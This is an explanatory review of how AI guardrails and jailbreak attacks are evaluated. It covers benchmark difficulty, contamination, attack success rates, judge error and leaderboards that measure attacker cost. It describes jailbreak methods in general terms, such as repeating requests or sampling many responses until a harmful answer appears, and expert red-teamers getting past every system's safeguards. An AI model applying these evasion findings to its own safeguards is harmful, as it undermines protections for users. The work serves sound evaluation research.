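In SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues base the three tiers on the structure of the policy. The first tier has separate rules, the second has interacting rules, and the third has invented concepts. Each conversation appears in all three tiers, so differences in topic or wording cannot explain the best model's fall from 54.0% to 12.9%.

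Testers can also run many systems and call an item hard if most of them fail on it. This measures difficulty directly, but the result depends on which systems they run. If they keep only the items that one guardrail missed, that guardrail necessarily scores zero on the new set, while a guardrail with different weaknesses may do well. Mislabelled items also collect in the hardest tier, because guardrails that classify them correctly are marked wrong.

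Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *BingoGuard* when they selected hard examples to train the guardrail of the same name. They looked for supposedly harmful responses that an early version of the guardrail had called safe. Some of these turned out to be harmless, so they left out any that two other guardrails also called safe. This removes labelling errors, but probably also some of the harmful responses that are hardest to detect.

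### Severity is a different scale

Yin and colleagues set the tiers of their own test set by severity. It has 988 responses on 11 topics, which people sorted into four levels of harm. The levels depend on features such as whether a response discusses a harmful act, gives instructions or encourages it, and whether it targets one person or a whole group. For invasion of privacy, level 1 is general discussion and level 4 is advice that someone could act on directly. These are the percentages of responses that each system flagged:

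| System | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (most severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

The mildest responses are the hardest to detect, but detection doesn't improve at every severity level. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both do slightly worse on level 4 than on level 3. Part of the pattern comes from differences in what policies count as unsafe. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of BingoGuard's training examples for safe/unsafe classification because including it lowered scores on other benchmarks, perhaps because those benchmarks' policies count such content as safe.

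"Hard" means different things in the three benchmarks. BingoGuard's top level is one of its two easiest, while SafePyramid's top tier is its hardest. XSTest's difficult safe prompts have no severity. A guardrail that flags more content would probably improve on BingoGuard's level 1 and get worse on XSTest, so asking which of the two is harder makes little sense.

A single detection rate also depends on the mix of levels in the test. Llama Guard 3 would catch about 28% of harmful responses if the test were split equally between levels 1 and 2, and about 76% if it were split equally between levels 3 and 4.

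Severity affects how much harm a miss does, and difficulty affects how often misses happen. Llama Guard 3 misses 89.8% of level 1 responses and 24.7% of level 4 responses. If a product receives equal numbers of each, and a level 4 miss does 100 times as much harm as a level 1 miss, the level 4 misses would do about 27 times as much harm in total, although level 4 is the easier tier.

A guardrail's numeric score is not a reliable measure of severity. BingoGuard's test set includes 279 requests that each have several responses of different severity. For 56 of them, Llama Guard 3's scores did not rank the responses in order of severity, so raising its threshold would not reliably limit its flags to the most severe responses.

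### Saturated test sets

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system passes nearly every item. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined results for 81 chat models in HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks. On three of the four datasets that test refusal of harmful requests, the mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 0.67, separated the models well enough for an item-by-item analysis.

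A benchmark can be saturated for one kind of system but not another. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B and Qwen3Guard 8B all have F1 scores above 98 on HarmBench's prompts. A prompt guard only has to recognise these requests, most of which are blunt, whereas a chat model has to refuse them.

Items that every system passes raise all the scores and shrink the differences between them. If 70% of a test set is that easy, and two guardrails get 50% and 80% of the remaining items right, their overall scores are 85% and 94%. A 30-point difference on the remaining items becomes a 9-point difference overall. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and removed all items on which every model had the same result, since these carried no information about differences between the models.

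Saturation does not necessarily mean that the problem is solved. The items may have been easy from the start, or developers may have adapted their systems to them. Some adaptation helps users, as when Meta removed Llama 2's system prompt partly in response to an early version of the XSTest results. But developers can also raise a score by training on the test items, which may not help anyone.

### A fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

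Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a system's training data. One way to check for it is to write new items and see whether scores fall on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this with ten guardrail models, using 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones.

Each guardrail classified every prompt once, and a program converted its output into "refuse" or "allow". The published prompts were mostly jailbreaks collected online, along with ordinary harmless requests. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or research. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new prompts. All nine guardrails in the reported breakdown did worse on the new prompts, and Granite Guardian 3.2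 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

Young argues that benchmark scores may be misleading because of contamination, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise. Young acknowledges, however, that the gap doesn't prove contamination and could come from a difference between the two sets of prompts.

Contamination is plausible. Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard partly on prompts from the collection of online jailbreaks that was Young's largest source of harmful prompts. BingoGuard was not among the ten guardrails, but its training data shows that guardrail developers use this collection. However, the two sets differ in at least three other ways.

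The first difference is the share of harmful prompts, which is about 62% in the published set (800 of 1,300) and 93% in the new one (135 of 145). A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 32 points even without contamination. One that flagged everything would rise from 62% to 93% and so appear to generalise best.

Recall on the harmful prompts alone avoids this problem. Young does not report it separately for the two sets, but it can be worked out to within a few points from the published accuracies. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. (Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but the totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts match the reported accuracies.)

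| Guardrail | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Recall, published | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall almost disappears when measured by recall, because the model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the published set and the new one. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, by between 53 and 62 points.

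Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had a small gap between the two sets, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either and got about a third of the harmless ones wrong. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict, so its score partly measures whether it gave a verdict at all.

The second difference is difficulty. Young designed the new prompts to be indirect, but some published prompts are hard as well, so publication alone evidently did not make a prompt easy. There were 291 prompts on which at least seven of the ten guardrails failed. Only 145 prompts are new, so at least 146 of those 291 must come from published datasets.

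The third is the safety policy behind the labels. The new prompts that a guardrail was supposed to flag include requests for a refund after the deadline. These may break a shop's rules, but few general safety policies forbid them. By contrast, 700 of the 800 harmful published prompts are jailbreaks, and Qwen3Guard's policy lists attempted jailbreaks as a violation in their own right. Its policy therefore fits the published set unusually well and the new set rather badly.

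### Separating contamination from difficulty

To measure contamination, a tester needs new prompts written in the style of the published ones. Here are invented recall figures for two guardrails:

| Harmful prompts | Guardrail P | Guardrail Q |
|---|---|---|
| Published, direct wording | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New, direct wording | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| New, indirect wording | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Young's comparison corresponds to the first and last rows, where P and Q look identical. The middle row shows that P does badly on indirect wording, while Q does badly on almost anything new. Only Q's results suggest contamination, although Q might instead have learned a narrow feature of the published prompts without training on them.

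All three sets should have the same share of harmful items, and the same people should label them under one policy. Each harmful prompt should have a harmless counterpart in the same style, so that a guardrail cannot score well by flagging every prompt that sounds like business or research.

Even careful writers may accidentally make the new direct prompts slightly harder than the old ones. The tester can check this by running both sets on a guardrail whose training ended before the old prompts were published. If that guardrail performs equally well on both sets but a later one does worse on the new set, contamination is the more likely explanation.

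The sets also have to be large. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, which is small compared with a fall of 57 points but larger than the 6.5-point fall for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Measuring the difference between recalls of 0.90 and 0.85 to within five points would require about 350 harmful prompts in each set. New prompts stop being new once the tester publishes them, so some testers keep theirs secret, as NIST does in a programme reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

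### Seven prompt templates

A guardrail model receives each item inside a template, the fixed text that contains its instructions. Young ran five of the guardrails on all 1,445 prompts with seven templates. Six were in the formats of particular guardrails, and one was generic.

| Guardrail | Accuracy with its own template | Lowest | Highest | Range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
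| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma 2B would rank third of the five guardrails with its best template and last with the generic one. None of the five did best with its own template, though for most the difference was small. Giving every guardrail the same template to be fair may therefore put some at a disadvantage, and using the test items to pick each one's best template overstates the results.

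Young's results don't support the paper's suggestion that stability across templates may indicate how well a guardrail generalises. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five guardrails and had the largest fall on new prompts, while Llama Guard 3 1B varied more but fell by only 9.9 points.

### Estimating difficulty from results

If several guardrails judge the same items, a statistical model can estimate how hard each item is and how able each guardrail is at the same time. In NIST's report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalised linear mixed models for analysing benchmarks. A simple model of this type, known in educational testing as the Rasch model, is

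ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b*

Here *P* is the probability that a guardrail classifies an item correctly, *θ* is the guardrail's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct classification. *P* is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. The model is "mixed" because each guardrail's ability can be a fixed unknown while the item difficulties are random draws from a wider population of items, usually normally distributed.

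Suppose that all the items in benchmark 1 are equally hard, and so are all those in benchmark 2. Three guardrails have these accuracies:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 73% | 27% |
| Guardrail B | 88% | not tested |
| Guardrail C | not tested | 50% |

Let the difficulty of benchmark 1 be zero. Guardrail A scores 73% on it, which is log-odds of 1, so A's ability is 1. A scores 27% on benchmark 2, which is log-odds of −1, so benchmark 2 has a difficulty of 2. Guardrail B scores 88% on benchmark 1, so its ability is 2. Guardrail C scores 50% on benchmark 2, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 2. B and C are therefore equally able, despite their different scores.

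Without guardrail A, testers couldn't tell whether C was a strong guardrail on a hard benchmark or a weak one on an easy benchmark, because adding the same number to C's ability and to the difficulty of the items leaves the predicted 50% unchanged. To place two benchmarks on one scale, testers need guardrails tested on both, or anchor items, which appear in both and are equally hard in each. For their anchors, Zhang, Patel and colleagues chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages.

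The links must also be free of contamination. If A's developers had trained it on benchmark 1, and it would otherwise have scored 50% there, its true ability would be 0. Benchmark 2 would then have a difficulty of 1, and C would have an ability of 1, making it weaker than B.

With enough links, the method works on a large scale. In a forum post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues mention the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar statistical model to combine about 40 AI capability benchmarks. They also point out that ability estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different items, so testers can give each model the items that reveal most about it.

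The Rasch model assumes that the same items are hard for all guardrails, apart from chance. Differences in safety policy break this assumption. So does mixing harmful and harmless items, because a stricter guardrail does better on the harmful ones and worse on the harmless ones. Rivera and colleagues found that chat models with high ability on HarmBench tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. For guardrails, fitting separate scales to harmful and harmless items would be safer.

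Even harmful items may need more than one scale. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. The prediction error was 0.470 with one ability per model (0.322 in a more flexible version) and 0.258 with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that a single ability described MultiJail well, but called the evidence borderline for a second multilingual benchmark. Evaluators therefore need to check whether one scale is enough for each set of items.

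Some models also include each item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates safer systems from less safe ones. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the right-hand side of the equation becomes *a*(*θ* − *b*), where *a* is the item's discrimination. A system one unit above the item's difficulty passes 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5 and 88% if *a* is 2. Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark they studied.

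Estimating these properties requires results from many systems. Rivera and colleagues had 192 chat models and still had to constrain the estimates to keep them stable. When they fitted the statistical model to half of the systems without these constraints, the 25 AdvBench items that seemed to discriminate best kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half, compared with 68% with the constraints.

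Studies of guardrails usually include far fewer systems. If five of ten guardrails classify an item correctly, the true rate among similar guardrails could be from about 20% to 80%. That range is too wide to assign the item to a tier. But the same ten guardrails can show whether one group of 100 items is harder for them than another.

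## Attack success rates and the judges behind them

Most of the tests described so far use items written in advance, but a person who wants a harmful answer can reword a blocked request and try again. To measure how well a system resists this, testers choose a set of harmful goals and make one or more attempts at each within a budget. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, then decides whether any output counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge reports a success.

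Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. To define that quantity, a tester must specify what counts as success, which population of goals the sample represents and what the attacker may do. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

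### One try against the best of 392

Testers often allow several tries per goal and count the goal as reached if any of them succeeds. If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 1% chance per try, this is about 10% for 10 tries, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392.

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a competing one on the same model, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 0.89 came from the best of 392 responses per goal, as ranked by a scoring model, while the 0.31 came from a single response. If all goals were equally vulnerable, a success chance of less than 0.6% per try would produce a rate of 0.89 over 392 tries. The two figures therefore don't show which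 attack is better. A fairer test would give both attacks the same number of tries.

A reader cannot correct such a comparison by putting the published one-try rate into the formula, because some goals are easier to reach than others. Suppose attacks on two models each have a one-try success rate of 20% over 100 goals. Attacks on the first model always succeed on the same 20 goals and never on the rest, so the rate after 49 tries is still 20%. On the second model, each try has a 20% chance of success on any goal, so the rate after 49 tries is nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiment. The one-try rate stayed near 0.2 across most configurations of a model, but the best-of-49 rate was much higher in some than in others.

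Repeating a harmful request can succeed almost as often as a deliberate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, using about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline in which they sent each harmful request once, unmodified. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 0.31, the best attack scored 0.88, and most attacks scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, without any attack, and reached 0.83. The two teams used different judges and configurations, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent effectiveness of some attacks comes from the number of tries.

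Repeating a prompt works because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A filter that always classifies the same text the same way would block every repeat of a blocked prompt. An attacker would have to change the wording, and a provider that suspends accounts after several blocked requests would limit the number of tries. An evaluation that reports a success rate for a guarded product therefore needs to state how many tries the attacker gets and what happens after a blocked one.

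### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with equal numbers of tries, an attack success rate can fail the second condition, valid measurement. One cause is that some goals listed as "harmful" are harmless. The 160 requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a chatbot could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. When a model answers harmless requests, its attack success rate rises even though it has done nothing wrong.

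The judge is another source of error. Let *α* be the true share of goals on which the attack succeeds. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. These are the judge's own recall and false alarm rate, separate from those of any guardrail under test. The judge reports a success in TPR × *α* of cases correctly and in FPR × (1 − *α*) of cases wrongly, so

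expected measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. An attack truly succeeds on half of the goals against each, and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems' outputs. These error rates follow from their figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, *α* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
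| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge more readily labels its outputs as successful attacks. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this, nor does checking that it is equally accurate on both.

Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack, since some attacks cause a model to produce invented or confused text that a judge classifies as compliance. Rules based on how a reply begins have become less reliable as models have changed. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview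 with Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, includes the example of a model that responds to a question about making explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. The reply may open helpfully, but it contains nothing dangerous.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

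This gives 0.50 for both systems in the table. But the tester needs separate error rates for each system, and for each attack when comparing several, which requires people to label a sample of outputs from each.

### Three guardrails as judges

Guardrail models can also serve as judges. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested whether retrieval makes models less safe by putting 346 harmful questions to five open models. Each model answered with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents. Three guardrail models, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 2B and WildGuard, judged every response.

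The researchers measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Chance agreement is high because all three judges labelled most responses safe. Given how often each judge flagged a response, a kappa of 0.66 corresponds to giving the same label about 90% of the time, and 0.47 or 0.48 to about 85%.

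The judges differed far more on particular topics than overall. These are the percentages of responses that each called unsafe:

| Topic of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| All topics | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

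ShieldGemma judged responses under four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and apparently almost never flagged fraud under any of them. If ShieldGemma were the only judge, the five models would look about eight times as likely to give an unsafe answer about chemical weapons as about cyberattacks. Under Llama Guard's labels, they would look more likely to give an unsafe answer about cyberattacks.

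Indira Saravanan and Fraser nevertheless found that the main trends were mostly the same whichever judge they used. By majority vote of the three judges, all five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. The formula for judge error shows that the measured rate rises whenever the true rate does, as long as TPR is higher than FPR and both stay the same across conditions. A poor judge can therefore still rank the conditions correctly, although the rates it reports will be wrong. Comparisons of one model under several conditions are safer than comparisons across topics, models or attacks, where the judge's errors are more likely to change.

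### When no attack succeeds

A tester may also find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a bound of 0.57% for no failures in 520 tries and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

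The bound assumes a perfect judge. If the judge detects only three quarters of real failures, the bound must be divided by 0.75, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.76%.

Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe system would pass without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% |
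| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Seeing no failures in 520 tries is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very weak evidence against one of 0.01%. Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. If a tester wants to know whether a system fails on 1% of tries or only 0.5%, this result lowers the odds of the 1% rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of practical size can provide the evidence needed for the rarest harms, and that developers need evidence of another kind.

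These figures all assume that tries are independent. When a benchmark contains families of similar prompts, a standard correction divides the number of tries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%.

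Reports also need to define a "try". Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The result gives the share of prompts with a failure, but readers cannot work out the share of responses that failed, which matters more to users. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tries. Kaur's proposed reporting template asks for both, along with the unit of counting, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related prompts.

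### Two attempts at a common measure

Two organisations have tried to make results under attack comparable by testing many systems in the same way. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, published a draft benchmark in October 2025. The benchmark's headline measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses to ordinary harmful requests minus the share of safe responses to the same requests under attack (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

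| | Resilience Gap | Attacker cost |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39 open-weight text models, anonymous | Seven commercial models, named |
| Harmful requests | 1,200 in 12 categories | 360 in five domains |
| Attacks | An undisclosed set, each applied to every request | 1,000 random combinations of known methods, and 500 chosen by an expert |
| What the attacker gets | The same tries against every system | As many tries as it takes |
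| What counts as success | Any unsafe response | An attack that works on more than 75% of a domain's requests |
| Real failures that the judge misses | 17.1% | 23.6% |
| Safe responses that the judge wrongly flags | 29.7% | 2.3% |

MLCommons measures how much damage an attacker does with a fixed amount of effort, while FAR.AI estimates how much effort a given level of damage takes. The two measures also test different layers of defence. Open-weight models often lack the filters that commercial models usually have, so the Resilience Gap probably reflects trained refusals more than guardrails.

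#### The Resilience Gap

The average share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. MLCommons also converts scores into five grades relative to a reference system, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack.

The gap is the score before an attack minus the score under attack, so a system that is already unsafe can have a small gap. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories (6.4 points), but its score started at only 59.3% and fell to 52.9%, the lowest under attack. Intellectual property had a gap of 22.3 points but the highest score under attack, 65.9%. A buyer needs the gap and both scores, all of which Goel and colleagues report.

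The gap also depends on which attacks are in the set. The two most effective attacks lowered scores a great deal, and the least effective hardly changed them. Every attack has equal weight, so adding weak ones shrinks the gap without making any system safer. A real attacker could use the strongest. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and say the draft is not meant to assess risk.

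The judge is a larger problem. Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 labelled items altered with all the attack methods. One missed 84.8% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1.3% of safe ones, while another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. If 20% of a system's responses were unsafe, the measured unsafe rate would be about 4% with the first judge, about 78% with the second, and about 40% with the one MLCommons chose.

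The chosen judge's error rates must have differed before and under attack. According to its published rates, the judge wrongly flags 29.7% of safe responses and correctly flags 82.9% of unsafe ones, so it should flag at least 29.7% of responses even from a perfectly safe system. Before the attack it flagged only 20.1%, so it must have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary responses. Under attack it flagged 39.9%, which would correspond to a true unsafe rate of about 19% at the published error rates. Some of the 19.8-point gap may therefore come from more false alarms on responses to attacks. Goel and colleagues say the judge is not accurate enough for a full release but consider its signal stable enough for draft grades.

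MLCommons planned the full version for the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published a taxonomy of attacks, which it described as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). The taxonomy assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how it works, so that different testers can draw comparable samples. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that without such categories, a change in the set of attacks can look like a change in a system's robustness. They held back comparative results, which would have risked misleading readers because nobody had yet checked the judge separately for each family of attacks. For the next benchmark they want the judge checked in this way, auditable code for generating the attacks, and results that other organisations can reproduce.

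#### The cost of finding an attack

FAR.AI's estimates for the four newest models it tested differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Model | Reliable attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Reliable attacks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
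| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. None of 1,000 random combinations worked, so by the rule of three their success rate is at most about 0.3%, and an attacker searching at random would need to try more than 300 on average. These bounds apply only to random search. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. The dollar figures therefore apply to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools but no particular skill.

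Timm and colleagues found that the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. This supports using low-effort random search to locate weak points, even though it underestimates how easily a skilled person could exploit them.

FAR.AI's judge errs in the opposite direction from MLCommons'. It counts a success only if the response complies, is relevant to the goal and contains enough of the harmful points on a checklist for that goal, so it rarely counts a failed attack as a success but misses 23.6% of real successes. According to the formula, an attack judged with these error rates needs a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured rate of about 69% on average and fail to qualify.

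Attacks also need a higher true success rate to qualify in some domains than in others, because the judge missed 11.4% of real successes on cyberattacks and 33% on biology. Assuming the judge's overall false alarm rate, a cyberattack would need to succeed on about 84% of requests to qualify. A biological attack that succeeded every time would be scored at only 67% on average, which is too low to qualify. Yet ten of the expert's biological attacks did qualify against an older model, Grok 4.3, so the judge's errors must vary between attacks. The judge may still account for part of the difference between domains.

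The check on the judge is weakest for the models with the best results. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses, including 200 from earlier Claude and GPT models. Those models had so few real failures that the overall miss rate comes almost entirely from Grok and Gemini. If the judge misses more failures when they are written in Claude's or GPT's style, the labelled sample would hardly show it. No attacks qualified against either model, so the large gap in cost is unlikely to be due to the judge alone, but a close ranking would need a better check.

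Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that known or easily found combinations of these attacks do not reliably get dangerous help from a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the standard a floor and says that a model that passes "is not certified secure". A failure is more informative, because it shows that an attacker can break the model with methods that other developers already defend against.

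### Fixed attacks age and adaptive ones are hard to repeat

Both projects use fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the system's behaviour. Testers can therefore run the same attacks on every system, but the results become outdated. Developers block widely circulated attacks, so Timm and colleagues adapted published methods instead of copying them. Contamination can also raise scores once the attacks are public. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to protect the benchmark and avoid helping attackers, but this prevents outsiders from checking or repeating the test. Replacing old attacks keeps a test relevant, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless testers run both sets of attacks on some of the same systems.

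An adaptive attacker studies each response and changes the next try. Timm and colleagues left such attacks for a later version because they cost much more, although they can be especially effective against the strongest systems, where fixed attacks stop working. The UK AI Security Institute uses experts who adapt their attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried, so the success rate was 100% throughout and could not rank the systems. The time needed was more informative, rising from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. But that time depends on who the experts are and what they already know, so even the same person cannot repeat the test from the same starting point.

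Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the responses before it. A hundred failed prompts in one campaign do not justify the bound of 3/100. To repeat the trial, a different tester has to start again without the first one's notes.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would lower those odds by only a third. The success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to interpret a failed campaign.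 Kaur recommends measuring that rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and also estimating how often the same campaign succeeds against an acceptable system. The second rate is harder to estimate because testers first have to establish that the system is acceptable.

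## Hallucination detectors tested on different tasks

A hallucination detector reads a model's answer, usually with supporting evidence, and flags text that the evidence does not support. Testers score it with the same measures as other guardrails, such as recall and the false positive rate. But the detector may have to flag a whole answer, one claim or a few words, and benchmark makers disagree about which errors count.

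Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination benchmarks by three features:

- Provenance is the origin of the errors. In a natural benchmark, models made the errors while doing an ordinary task. In a semi-natural one, testers made errors more likely, for instance by withholding a document the model needed. In a synthetic one, a person or a model inserted the errors on purpose.
- Typology is the set of distinctions that the labels make. Some benchmarks only distinguish hallucinated from sound text. Others separate contradictions from unsupported additions, or name specific errors such as a confused person or a faulty inference.
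- Granularity is the unit that annotators label, which may be the whole response, a claim or a span (a marked stretch of text).

### A score for a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov write a detector's score as

*S*(*d*; *B*) = 𝔼[*μ*(*ℓ̂*, *ℓ*)], where *ℓ̂* = *Π*(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *d* is the detector and *B* is the benchmark. A benchmark consists of a distribution of items, their provenance, their granularity, a set of possible labels, a rule for annotators and a metric.
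- *x* is the input to the language model, *y* is the model's output, and *E* is the available evidence, such as a source document.
- *d*(*x*, *y*, *E*) is the detector's raw output, which might be a number between 0 and 1 or a list of doubtful claims.
- *Π* converts that output into the benchmark's format, for instance by applying a threshold. The result is the predicted label *ℓ̂*.
- *ℓ* is the benchmark's own label, and the metric *μ* measures how well the two labels agree.
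- 𝔼 is the average over items drawn from the benchmark's distribution.

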